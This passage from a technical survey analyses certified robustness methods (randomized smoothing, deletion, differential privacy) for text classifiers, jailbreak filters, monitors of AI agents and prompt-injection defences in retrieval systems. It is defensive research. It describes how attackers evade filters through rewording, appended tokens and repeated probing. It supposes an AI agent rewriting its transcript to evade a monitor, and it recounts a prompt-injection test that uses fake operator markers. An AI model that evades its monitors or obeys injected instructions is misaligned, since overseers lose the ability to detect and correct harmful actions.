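PixelDP's rule lost most of the available radius with Gaussian noise, but it loses none here. If a replaced word is visible in a copy, it identifies with certainty which message the copy came from. Otherwise, the copy gives no information about its source. The trade-off function is therefore the straight line 1 − δ − a until it reaches zero, and the single pair (0, δ) describes it completely.

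The number of replacements covered depends on the share of words that stays visible and hardly at all on the length of the message. With 200 of 2,000 words visible, the same score would still cover five replacements, which is 0.25% of the text, compared with 2.5% of a 200-word message.

### Inserted and deleted words

Inserting a single word voids a RanMASK certificate because it changes the length of the text. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) solves this by deleting words at random instead of masking them. It deletes each word independently with probability D and closes the gaps. The attacker may insert, delete or substitute words, and the certified radius is the number of these edits the certificate covers.

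Random deletions can protect even against insertions, as long as the original and the attacked text often shrink to the same shorter text. The proof uses their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If the attacker substitutes r words, each text has r words outside this list. All r disappear with probability D^r, and what remains is then a random selection from the common subsequence. Deletion is therefore (0, 1 − D^r)-DP for r substitutions, just as masking was.

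Substitutions turn out to be the worst case, so the same radius covers any mixture of edits. In CERT-ED, which extends the method from two labels to many and applies it to ordinary text, Huang and colleagues give the radius as

r = ⌊ln(1 − (p − q)/2) / ln D⌋.

With D = 0.9 and scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the fraction is 5.67, so the certificate covers five edits of any kind. The masking example gave the same number against a less capable attacker. The bound is not the tightest possible, because many different deletions can produce the same shorter text, which makes the likelihood ratios in the Neyman–Pearson argument too hard to compute.

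In this example, the certificate covers six insertions if the attacker can only insert words, and 21 deletions if the attacker can only delete them. Anyone who reads the published tables as listing the attacker's own edits will get these two cases the wrong way round, because the underlying theorem's limits apply to the edits that turn the attacked text back into the original. To see why 21 insertions cannot be safe, suppose the base model changes its answer whenever its input contains the word "zebra", and the attacker inserts "zebra" 21 times. All 21 copies disappear only 11% of the time, so the vote changes. The reversal does not affect the radius for mixed edits.

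The RS-Del experiments were on malware detection, where the "words" are the bytes of a program file. The table compares the median certified radius on one dataset with the largest radius a unanimous vote could give, which is ln 2 / ln(1/D), rounded down.

| Bytes deleted | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
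| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median is at or very near the maximum in every row, so the vote was almost unanimous for at least half the files. The deletion rate, not the classifier's confidence, limited the radius. Programs apparently repeat so much evidence that a detector can work from one byte in 200. On a second dataset, however, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% when 99% of the bytes were deleted.

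A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in this dataset, but small edits can matter. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written malware rules and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could evade most of those rules by editing that few bytes. Four of the six published attacks they tried made changes well beyond the certified radius. The smoothed detector resisted four of the six attacks better than the ordinary one did, though no proof covers changes that large.

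They also raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes by lowering the share of votes needed to flag a file. The deletion rate stayed at 99.5% and the accuracy stayed the same. By the radius formula, 582 bytes corresponds to flagging a file when about 5% of its copies look malicious. Harmless files then have a radius of at most about 11 bytes, a reasonable trade-off because few attackers want a harmless file flagged.

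On ordinary text, CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on four of five datasets. The exception was AG News, whose articles average 38 words. RanMASK's blanks help the base model there because they preserve the length of the text and the positions of the visible words. On satirical news articles averaging 385 words, with 95% of the words removed, CERT-ED had an accuracy of 92.1% and a median radius of eight words, compared with 90.1% and seven words for RanMASK. CERT-ED is also about three times faster, because its base model processes much shorter texts.

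Both methods helped against real attacks. TextFooler, which replaces important words with near-synonyms, reduced an unprotected classifier's accuracy on IMDB to 8%, compared with 53% for RanMASK and 54% for CERT-ED. Some of the other results make both defences look stronger than they are, because Huang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it ran out of time. On the satirical news articles, every run of one attack timed out against both methods.

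### Deletion rates that depend on length

A long message can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and remain recognisable. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the deletion rate rise with the number of words n:

D(n) = max(D₀, 1 − k/n).

For all texts above a certain length, this keeps an average of k words. In the IMDB experiments with D₀ = 0.9, k is 23, so a 230-word review loses 90% of its words on average and a 1,000-word review loses 97.7%. A unanimous vote on the longer review covers 29 substitutions at the 97.7% rate, compared with six at 90%.

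The attacker can now influence the noise, because inserting or deleting words changes the deletion rate. Lyu and colleagues found that earlier methods that adapted the noise to each image failed because attackers could influence it. AdaptDel's proof directly compares the deletion rates for the original and altered texts. The probability of keeping a particular set of words depends only on how many words it contains, so the proof sorts the possible outcomes by that number and builds the worst case by adding them in order, much as in the Neyman–Pearson argument. The program then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at radius 1, then 2, and so on until a combination fails.

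A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and, after the slash, the mean certified radius in words, counting wrongly classified texts as zero. The first three methods remove 90% of the words from a text of average length. Yelp contains restaurant and shop reviews with ratings from one to five stars, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN contains reliable and unreliable news.

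| Dataset | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 57.2% / 0.61 | 58.6% / 0.75 | 57.0% / 0.99 | 56.2% / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 86.9% / 2.33 | 88.3% / 2.35 | 88.0% / 2.86 | 88.1% / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.7% / 5.09 | 97.8% / 5.03 | 97.7% / 6.25 | 96.9% / 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2% | 97.9% / 4.83 | 98.2% / 4.94 | 97.9% / 5.65 | 95.1% / 10.69 |

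Huang and colleagues report an average gain of over 50% in the mean radius. Most of the gain comes from AdaptDel+ on the last two datasets. AdaptDel itself improves on CERT-ED by 14% to 32%.

Much of the gain from AdaptDel+ comes from deleting more words, which does not require adapting the deletion rate to text length. On LUN, a typical AdaptDel+ certificate covers about 29 orders of magnitude more altered texts than a typical CERT-ED certificate at 90% deletion. Raising CERT-ED's deletion rate to 95% achieves about 24 of those 29 orders, with an accuracy of 96.1%, a point higher than that of AdaptDel+. Adapting the rate helps, especially on long texts, but by less than the comparison with CERT-ED at 90% deletion suggests.

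These text experiments also allow a 5% chance that any given certificate is false, fifty times the usual rate for images, although a stricter standard would have had very little downside.

### Filtering the noisy copies

Masked text is hard to read, so SelfDenoise, a method from 2024, uses a language model to fill in the blanks before classification. The language model receives only the masked text, so this step is post-processing and the guarantee still holds, but it requires many extra model runs.

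Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to get the same benefit with less computation in *CluCERT*. A language model first ranks the input's words by importance and keeps a fixed number. The system then makes 1,000 copies and replaces a random selection of words in each with synonyms from WordNet and other sources. It converts each copy into an embedding, groups copies with similar meanings, and discards all but the largest group. ChatGPT-3.5 labels the remaining copies.

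On AG News, CluCERT reports an average radius of 3.51 words, compared with 3.08 for SelfDenoise and 2.78 for RanMASK. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the figures are 1.58, 1.38 and 1.24. On school mathematics problems, CluCERT's average radius is 1.16. It runs 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise. Filtering adds little to the radius, which is still 3.38 on AG News without it.

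These radii are not valid certificates, because filtering changes the votes without reducing what an attacker can do. Suppose a system makes 1,000 masked copies of the 200-word message and the filter discards half. Of the remaining 500, 475 vote for the top label and 25 for its rival. With these shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the top label would seem safe against five replaced words. But with five replacements, about 413 of the 1,000 copies contain a replaced word. In the worst case, all of these switch from the top label to the rival, which then wins by about 438 votes to 62.

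A filter can keep the guarantee if it applies a fixed rule to each copy separately and uses only the masked text. "Discarded" is then another possible output, so the post-processing property applies. The certifier must still count votes as shares of all 1,000 copies, including the discarded ones. In the example, the shares are 0.475 and 0.025, and the certificate covers two words.

CluCERT's filter does not meet this condition. It chooses the largest group after comparing all the copies, so an attacker may be able to change which group is largest. The paper's clustering theorem assumes that filtering raises the top label's share and lowers the others, then uses the new shares in the old formula without showing that the old limit on an attacker's influence applies to filtered votes.

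Other steps also weaken the guarantee. The proof assumes that the replacement for a hidden word depends only on the visible words, but looking up a synonym requires knowing the hidden word. Information about the attacker's word therefore bypasses the noise, as it did in a network with a badly placed skip connection. The ranking stage also uses the whole unmasked text, so changing one word of a message could change which other words the system keeps. The radius measures changes to the shortened text, not to the user's message.

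The formula also multiplies δ by a factor γ, which is meant to represent how often a visible altered word changes the prediction. In the worst case γ is 1, but Wang and colleagues assume it roughly equals the top label's score and use that score instead. For the 200-word message, this raises the certificate from five altered words to six, although with six altered words the top score could fall to 0.477.

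CluCERT may still be a useful defence. In tests on AG News with Vicuna, an open language model, the TextBugger attack succeeded 29.8% of the time against CluCERT, 34.4% against SelfDenoise and 47.1% against RanMASK.

### Meaning and the number of edits

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Huang and colleagues point out in RS-Del that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a certificate with a radius of one would force the classifier to give both the same label. Allowing only substitutions from a synonym table avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only attackers who use only those substitutions.

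A paraphrase can keep the meaning of a whole message while changing most of its words, and an attacker with a language model can produce one in seconds. A guarantee against five edits in 200 words does not cover a rewritten paragraph, or even one added sentence of ordinary length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

Larger radii require deleting more words, and how much this lowers accuracy depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. The table shows AdaptDel's accuracy and mean radius as the deletion rate for a text of average length rises.

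| Words deleted | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.9% / 0.16 | 94.6% / 0.34 | 98.2% / 0.53 |
| 80% | 63.1% / 0.61 | 90.6% / 1.61 | 98.0% / 3.20 |
| 90% | 57.0% / 0.99 | 88.0% / 2.86 | 97.7% / 6.25 |
| 95% | 48.4% / 1.41 | 85.3% / 4.26 | 97.7% / 11.58 |

Signs of spam often appear throughout a message, so a filter can recognise it from a twentieth of the words. A star rating may depend on a few adjectives, and on Yelp the classifier loses about 20 percentage points of accuracy for an average radius of less than two words. The method therefore suits texts in which most words support the label. It suits a harmful-request classifier less well when a long harmless document contains one dangerous sentence, because deletion can remove most or all of that sentence. At 90% deletion, a 15-word sentence keeps one or two words on average and disappears completely from about a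 fifth of the copies.

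## Whether safety filters and monitors can be certified

A safety filter is a classifier that blocks or flags harmful requests to a language model or harmful answers from it. A monitor is a model that reads another model's inputs, outputs or actions and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. Opponents try to get harmful material past both, so each needs a guarantee that if it flags a harmful item, it will also flag every version of that item an opponent can produce with a limited number of changes.

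This is a weaker requirement than an ordinary certificate, because it protects only the "harmful" label. An opponent usually gains little from having a harmless message blocked, so the operator can raise an alarm well before half of the noisy copies look harmful. Huang and colleagues used such a lower threshold in their malware experiments, and it works with any kind of noise described so far.

### Lowering the alarm threshold

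In the masking example, each copy of the 200-word message shows 20 words. Suppose the base model flags 95% of the copies. Replacing some of the message's words lowers that share by at most δ, the chance that a copy shows at least one replaced word. The table shows how many replaced words the certificate covers at different alarm thresholds.

| Alarm threshold (share of copies flagged) | Replaced words covered | Lowest possible flagged share |
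|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.537 |
| 0.25 | 11 | 0.254 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 0.104 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 0.017 |
| 0 | 26 | 0.003 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 more than triples the coverage without changing the noise or the base model. It also causes more false alarms, since the filter now flags a harmless message if a tenth of its copies look harmful. Masking makes this more likely because it can hide the words that make a message harmless, such as "how to prevent".

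Below 0.1 the gains shrink, because the base model's errors start to limit them. With 27 replaced words, only 4.7% of the copies hide all 27, and those copies could all be among the 5% that the base model fails to flag.

The general rule is half of the condition for labels. If the base model flags a share p of the copies and f is the trade-off function of the noise, the flagged share after an attack is at least f(1 − p). The alarm is safe if this exceeds the threshold τ. For Gaussian noise the certified radius becomes

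R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

With p = 0.99, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the radius from 2.33σ to 3.61σ.

### Certified filters for harmful requests

In *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) certified filters they made by prompting a language model to label each request safe or unsafe. They wanted proofs because attack tests had given misleading results. When they attacked several defences with full access to the models, the defences without randomness withstood 0% to 2% of attacks. Three randomised defences seemed to withstand 62% to 88% of attacks that added 20 tokens to the end of a request. But Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness had only interfered with the program searching for an attack. Ending the request with a short sentence withdrawing it would have changed the filter's answer every time.

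Recasting the Neyman–Pearson argument as a knapsack problem, with the possible noisy copies as the items, lets a computer find the worst case for any random noise on text.

The noise either masks each token with probability β or replaces it with a random token. For masking, if the attacker changes d tokens, the flagged share is at least

p − (1 − β^d),

since a copy hides all the changed tokens with probability β^d. Random replacement can never do worse for the same p, but with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens its advantage almost vanishes.

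When the attacker may change tokens anywhere in the request, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1, because short requests depend on a few key words. At that setting, four changed tokens are all hidden in only one copy in 10,000. To get useful certificates, they lowered the alarm threshold to 0.0046%, which is the 99% upper confidence bound on the share of flagged copies when none of 100,000 is flagged.

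The table shows the average number of changed tokens covered on AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests.

| Base model | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Ceiling from the requests themselves | 2.12 | 2.12 |

The ceiling comes from the smallest number of word changes that would make each request harmless, minus one. GPT-4o is within 5% of it, so a better proof or a stronger model could add very little on these requests.

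The low threshold means the filter has to check many copies of each incoming message. The certificate applies to the exact share of copies flagged, which an operator has to estimate by sampling. Two changed tokens could lower that share to about 1%, and the operator would then need about 300 copies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flagged. Four changed tokens could lower it to 0.01%, which would require about 30,000 copies. With 30,000 copies, a harmless message whose flagged share is just below the threshold would also produce at least one flagged copy about 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of runs limits practical use.

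Attacks that only add tokens to the end are easier to certify against, because the original request stays intact. Chen and colleagues pad each request with 50 arbitrary tokens, let the attacker overwrite some of the padding, and apply the noise only there. With β = 0.25 and random replacement they report an average of 6.41 tokens. (The abstract attributes this to GPT-4o, but the results table lists it under Llama-3-8B.)

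That average conflicts with the 0.046% threshold that Chen and colleagues give for this noise level. Six added tokens are all hidden in only 0.024% of the copies, which is below the threshold, so no certificate could cover more than five. The published average is consistent with the lower threshold of 0.0046%, which allows seven. But Chen and colleagues chose each threshold to be as low as possible without false alarms, so the lower one presumably caused some at this noise level.

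Raising β to 1 erases all the added text, so the certificate covers additions of any length. Chen and colleagues point out that this reproduces erase-and-check, a defence from 2023 that runs a filter on shortened versions of a message and flags the message if any of them looks harmful. Its proof needs no probability theory. If the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check will also flag the request with added text, because the original is one of the versions it tests. But the method also flags a message that begins with a harmful request and then withdraws it.

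### Chains from harmless to harmful messages

The ceiling in the table follows from an argument that applies to every filter. Chen and colleagues use the example of a request to make a bomb, which becomes a request to make a cake when one word changes. A filter that flags the first request and passes the second cannot be certified to keep its decision on either one when a single word changes.

More generally, suppose a harmful message and a harmless one are K changes apart and the filter is right about both. If the harmful message has a certified radius of r₁ and the harmless one has r₂, then

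r₁ + r₂ ≤ K − 1.

Otherwise some message between them would lie within both radii, and the filter would have to flag it and pass it at once. A one-sided certificate lets the operator drop r₂, but r₁ still cannot exceed K − 1.

If a chain of small edits turns a harmless message into a harmful one, the filter's decision must switch somewhere along the chain, and the messages on either side of the switch cannot be certified. Noise makes the switch more gradual by limiting how much each edit can change the flagged share. In the masking example, lowering the flagged share from 95% to 5% takes at least 21 word changes. If the only harmful part of the 200-word message is a 15-word sentence that someone could replace with a harmless one, no base model, however good, can flag 95% of the copies of the harmful version and only 5% of the harmless version's. The operator must accept lower confidence on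 one of the two versions or use less noise.

Repeating the harmful content lengthens the chain. When Chen and colleagues wrote each AdvBench request five times in a row, the ceiling rose from 2.12 to 14.6 changed words. The certificates grew more slowly, with the average for Llama-3-8B rising from 1.44 to 6.84 tokens under masking at β = 0.25. An average of 6.84 exceeds the limit of five at the stated threshold, so it too seems to depend on the lower threshold.

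A certificate can exceed the ceiling only if the filter flags something harmless or the ceiling is too low. When GPT-4o filled in the masked words before Llama-3-8B classified the request, the average certificate reached 2.76. Chen and colleagues explain that their ceiling allows ungrammatical edits, whereas GPT-4o tends to restore a grammatical request. Such a filter may flag a garbled message that a person would consider harmless.

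The chain argument does not prove that an attack exists, because the messages near the switch may be too vague or incomplete to help an attacker. Whether they are depends on where the filter switches, which no bound on edits can determine.

### A rule that certifies too much

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger radii. The method keeps the system's own instructions fixed, which the attacker cannot alter, and hides a random selection of the user's tokens by stopping the model from attending to them. Because ordinary models handle partly hidden text badly, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on such text. With 70% of the tokens left visible, the fine-tuned model reportedly had an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

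The theorem behind this figure does not match its proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every changed token. The proof correctly shows that the label is safe if p − q > 2 − 2ρ, which is the usual masking rule with δ = 1 − ρ. But the theorem gives the condition as p − q > 1 − 2ρ, and the algorithm uses this weaker test.

If each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies. A base model that complies whenever that token is present would switch 70% of the votes, so no majority vote can be certified against even one changed token. The same is true if each copy keeps 50% of the tokens, and at 30% the certificate covers at most one changed token.

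Even the incorrect rule cannot produce an average radius of 14.6. With the stated 100,000 samples and a failure rate of one in a thousand, the largest radius it can give is seven tokens when 70% of tokens remain visible. Another table in the same paper gives a median radius of eight for this setting, which is also above that limit.

A low alarm threshold would restore a small guarantee. If the filter raised an alarm whenever more than 1% of the copies looked harmful, a unanimous vote of "harmful" with 70% of the tokens visible would guarantee an alarm even after three token changes. The fine-tuning may also be a useful defence without a certificate. Cheng and colleagues report that it cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 96.5% to 94.1%.

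### Filters for text and images together

Some posts are harmful only because of how a picture and its caption combine. If an attacker alters both, separate certificates for the text and the image are not enough, because small losses from each can add up to a wrong answer. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a joint certificate for random changes to the tokens and Gaussian noise on the image.

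For masked text, the flagged share after an attack that changes d tokens and shifts the image by r standard deviations is at least

β^d · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/β^d) − r),

provided that p is above 1 − β^d. This has the same form as the joint guarantee that Saxena and colleagues proved for backdoors, with a copy that shows a changed token in place of a model trained on altered data.

The formal theorem assumes that the original text could produce every copy that the attacked text can produce. Masking breaks this assumption, because the original could not produce a copy that contains the attacker's token. The formula is still correct, since the worst-case base model never flags such copies. Random replacement, which Delattre and colleagues used in their main experiments, satisfies the assumption.

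They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier that reads text and images. They selected 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes. In each example, the classifier rated the picture and the text safe separately but unsafe together. The joint certificate covered 3.07 added tokens on average, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that ignored attacks on the image. The joint certificate also covered an image change with an ℓ2 norm of 3.76 when combined with one added token.

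When the attacker could change any word of the caption, the average fell to 0.33 tokens. In one example, replacing "love" with "hate" can reverse the decision. Delattre and colleagues averaged over only about 100 examples, chosen because at least one method could certify something about them. The average over all 400 examples is presumably much lower.

They took the 0.0046% alarm threshold from Chen and colleagues, who had used a threshold ten times higher for the same amount of text noise, and they give no false alarm rate for harmless pairs of pictures and captions. Within the certified limits, their own attacks raised the share of copies labelled safe to about 74%. The paper also describes this figure as a share of trials, but its argument makes sense only if it is a share of copies. A majority vote would have let these memes through. The certificate still holds because the threshold is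 so low that the remaining 26% far exceeds it.

In the worst case the certificate allows, only 0.0046% of the copies would still look unsafe. An operator would need about 65,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Delattre and colleagues report that 10,000 runs with image noise took 156 seconds on an H100 processor, so at that rate checking one meme would take about 17 minutes.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the same 2026 conference, works on text alone, keeping a random subset of the tokens and adding Gaussian noise to their embeddings. The certificate depends on how many tokens the attacker changes and how far each one moves in the embedding space, so replacing a word with a closely related one weakens the guarantee less than replacing it with an unrelated one. This refinement helps only against attackers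 who stay close to the original words, because an attacker who can insert any token can choose a distant one.

Both methods handle added text by padding every message to a fixed length and counting the addition as a change to the padding. This works for text added at the end of a message, but an insertion near the beginning still counts as a change to almost the whole text.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies the answers of models that read images and write text. Written answers vary too much to be counted as votes, so a separate classifier first labels each one as harmful or harmless. The model and classifier together serve as the base model, and the usual certificate applies to the label.

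The theory assumes a limit on the second classifier's error rate, without which a certified "harmless" label might be wrong. The limit has to hold for the answers an attacked model might give, and measuring the error rate on ordinary answers does not establish that.

Seferis and colleagues also find that using a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of samples causes minimal loss. But the loss is considerable when the votes are nearly unanimous, because under the caps given earlier, going from 100,000 runs to 1,000 lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 2.46σ. Chen and colleagues also considered certifying a model's answers through a judge, but concluded that their bounds might be too weak to be practical.

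### Monitoring network traffic

An intrusion detector is a monitor whose inputs are mostly numbers, and Gaussian noise suits numbers much better than words. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses language models to classify network connections from features such as packet sizes, port numbers and timing. Li adds noise only to the 14 to 27 features that a remote attacker can set directly. Noise on the other features lowers accuracy without protecting against anything the attacker can do. In one comparison, restricting the noise reduced the share of connections the detector declined to classify from 68% to 8%.

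Most of the gain came from training on noisy data. Certified accuracy was between 14% and 57% without this training, and rose to between 68% and 100% with it on two of three datasets. On the third, the standard training failed, but more noisy copies raised certified accuracy to 76% for one model and 69% for another. When Li trained a competing model with noise on all features, the advantage of restricting the noise fell to between 4 and 19 percentage points.

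The median certified radius was between about 0.45 and 0.96, depending on the noise level. Li used only 200 runs per connection because each run requires a language model. With 200 runs, the largest possible radius, from a unanimous vote, is 1.83σ, or 0.46 at σ = 0.25, so the number of runs seems to have limited the median at that noise level.

These radii cover changing every controllable feature by 5% of its range, but usually not switching a single on/off flag in a packet header, which is a change of 1.0. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags because an attacker within the certified radius cannot switch one, but a real attacker can do so easily.

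The certificate also requires all the other features to stay fixed. Li classes overall traffic rates as only indirectly controllable and adds no noise to them. But an attacker who sends larger packets also changes those rates, so a real attack may change features that the proof assumes are constant.

### Verifying a classifier from the inside

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a way to verify classifiers without DP or random noise. The method draws a region around the activations that a classifier computes for known harmful prompts just before its final decision. A verifier then checks whether the classifier would flag every point in the region.

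This check is quick because the last step of the classifier is monotonic. The classifier usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that rises with the total. Inside a box-shaped region, the total is lowest when each activation with a positive weight is at its minimum and each one with a negative weight is at its maximum. If the classifier flags this point, it flags the whole box, so a single pass through the weights gives an exact answer.

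All the boxes failed this test for three classifiers built on GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT, even though the classifiers did well in ordinary tests. The paper also models the harmful activations as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, which gives a probability of coverage instead of a yes-or-no answer. Coverage was 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama-3.1-8B. For BERT it was 55% at the threshold that worked best in ordinary use, and complete only at an extremely cautious threshold.

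A hole in a box is a weaker finding than a successful attack, because there may be no message that produces those activations. Even a box without holes would not certify the monitor against rewording, since a reworded message may have activations outside the box. The method avoids counting edits, but a certificate would still require showing that every message with the same harmful meaning has activations inside the box.

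### How real attacks differ from certified changes

In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate describes whatever input the system receives, which an attacker may already have altered. The system can give the altered input the wrong label and still certify a large radius around it. Certificates can also help attackers, because a radius shows them where searching for an attack would be futile. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see the radii. They also worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead people to leave out other protections.

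The first objection is weaker for a one-sided filter, as long as the operator does not treat a pass as certified. When a message passes, the operator learns only that it is not a slightly edited version of something the filter would flag with high confidence. The second objection applies to attacks outside the certified radius, since knowing the radius does not help an attacker within it. Keeping the radii private is sensible, although an attacker with a copy of the model could compute them.

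Chen and colleagues partly share the third concern. They describe their bounds as a way to understand the worst case and say that safety training and adjusted prompts may be far more practical.

A deeper problem for filters is that the attacker writes the whole message. In image classification, the certificate covers slight changes to a real photograph, but a harmful request need not have an original version. If the filter flags one wording, the attacker can try a completely different one, which the certificate for the first wording does not cover.

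Experiments with ordinary-looking attack text support this concern. Chen and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to a prompt, then uses a model to repair it before a chat model answers. It worked well against automated attacks that produce strange strings of tokens. But against one attack written in natural language, Vicuna-7B withstood 66% of attempts without the defence and only 16% to 30% with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the repair step rephrased the harmful requests in less obvious terms.

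Masking certifies a result against about the same number of replaced words whatever the length of the text, so the certificate covers an even smaller proportion of a long transcript. If a monitor checks masked copies of a 20,000-word record of an AI agent's work, each showing 10% of the words, it might flag 95% of them. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, the alarm is still certified against only 17 replaced words, less than 0.1% of the text. An agent that is trying to evade the monitor may have written most of the record.

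The evidence of harm in such a record may also be a single command, and most copies would show only fragments of it. One remedy is to check each step separately and raise an alarm if any step is flagged. If m steps are flagged and each has a certified radius of r words, an attacker has to change at least m(r + 1) words to clear them all. But false alarms accumulate across steps. With 100 steps and a false alarm rate of 0.1% for each, about 10% of harmless records would set off the monitor.

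Repeated attempts create two risks. The first is that an attacker gets lucky, because the filter uses only a sample of noisy copies and each attempt has a small chance of drawing an unusually favourable one. This risk falls quickly as the margin between the certified score and the alarm threshold grows. In the 200-word example with a threshold of 0.1, replacing ten words leaves a flagged share of at least 0.29. With 300 copies, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of missing such a message below one in a billion, so even millions of attempts would probably fail. If all 17 words are replaced, the share could be as low as 0.104, and a sample of 300 copies would then often miss the message.

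The second risk is that the attacker learns from each refusal and moves further from the flagged wording. More samples do not help, because the successful message may lie outside every certified radius. An operator can limit the number of attempts or suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter, but these measures are weaker when the attacker can easily open new accounts or test messages on a private copy of the filter.

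## Limiting the influence of untrusted text on an answer

A filter has to recognise harmful text, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Another approach lets a language model read untrusted text but limits how much that text can change the answer. Untrusted text is a problem mostly in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches the web or a database for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) explains that standard language models join everything they read into one sequence of tokens and process all of it in the same way. An instruction hidden in a retrieved web page can therefore control the answer, an attack called prompt injection.

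DP fits this problem well if neighbouring inputs are defined as the same prompt with and without one marked passage. The certificates for text classifiers covered a handful of changed words, but here the attacker may write the whole passage, at any length. The guarantee compares the probability of each possible answer with what it would have been without the passage.

### Mixing two predictions for each token

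Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-FUSION*, describe a method that gives such a guarantee. They designed it mainly for privacy, to let a model paraphrase a court record or a doctor's note without revealing the names in it. The same procedure works for an untrusted passage:

1. Run the model on the prompt without the marked passage. This gives a probability for every possible next token, a distribution called Q here.
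2. Run it again on the full prompt, which gives a second distribution, P.
3. Mix the two as λP + (1 − λ)Q, where the weight λ lies between 0 and 1.
4. Choose the largest λ for which the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the mixture and Q, in both directions, stays within a fixed budget b.
5. Draw the next token from the mixture, add it to both prompts, and start again.

The divergence never falls as λ rises, so a computer can find the right λ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. λ is 1 when the passage hardly changes the prediction, which lets the model use the passage freely, and close to zero when the passage changes the prediction a lot.

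At order 2 there is also a formula for the weight. Let D be the divergence of P from Q. Mixing multiplies the difference between P and Q by λ, and e^D − 1 is an average of the squared relative difference, so it shrinks by λ². The weight can therefore be at most

λ = √((e^b − 1) / (e^D − 1)),

or 1 if D is already within the budget. The limit in the other direction can only lower λ further.

Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model certain to write a word that it would otherwise write one time in a million. Then e^D is a million. With a budget of 1.0, λ is 0.0013, so the model writes the word with a probability of 0.13%. The probability is 1.2% with a budget of 5 and 15% with a budget of 10. An attacker who wants to force a phrase faces these odds again at every token that the model would not have written by itself.

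### The injection test

Thareja and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. They took 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies several background passages with each question, and paired each question with each of ten short phrases, such as "HELLO 3000" and "I HATE HUMANS", to make 1,000 poisoned pairs. For each pair, they added the phrase to one passage with an order to say it before anything else, inside markers that imitate a message from the system's operator. An attack succeeded if the model repeated the phrase word for word.

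The table lists the results alongside the proof's guarantees. Its last two columns give the highest probability an outcome can have with the passage if its probability without the passage is one in a million.

| Budget per token | Injections that succeeded | Proven limit, 10-token answer | Proven limit, 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.105% | 0.165% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 14.8% | none |
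| 5 | 0.2% | none | none |
| 10 | 12.8% | none | none |
| No defence | 51.2% | none | none |

The paper's main text gives the success rate without a defence as at least 90%, but only the most effective of the ten phrases reached 90%. The least effective succeeded 3% of the time. The averages also don't show the large differences between phrases under the defence. At a budget of 10, one phrase succeeded in 51% of cases and another in none.

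These results are encouraging, but the attacks were not designed to defeat the defence. Each was an attempt to force a fixed phrase at the start of the answer, where the method is strongest. An attacker who knew about the mixing could instead try at every position to insert a single damaging word. With a budget of 1.0 and the one-in-a-million word from before, the attacker would have a 12% chance of success over 100 positions. Counting only exact repetitions also misses subtler effects, such as an answer that recommends the attacker's product in the model's own words.

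### Adding up the budget over an answer

The proven limits come from the Rényi bound on event probabilities. If an outcome E has probability Q(E) without the passage, then at order 2 its probability with the passage is at most √(e^D · Q(E)), where D is the divergence for the whole answer. By composition, D is at most the per-token budget times the number of tokens.

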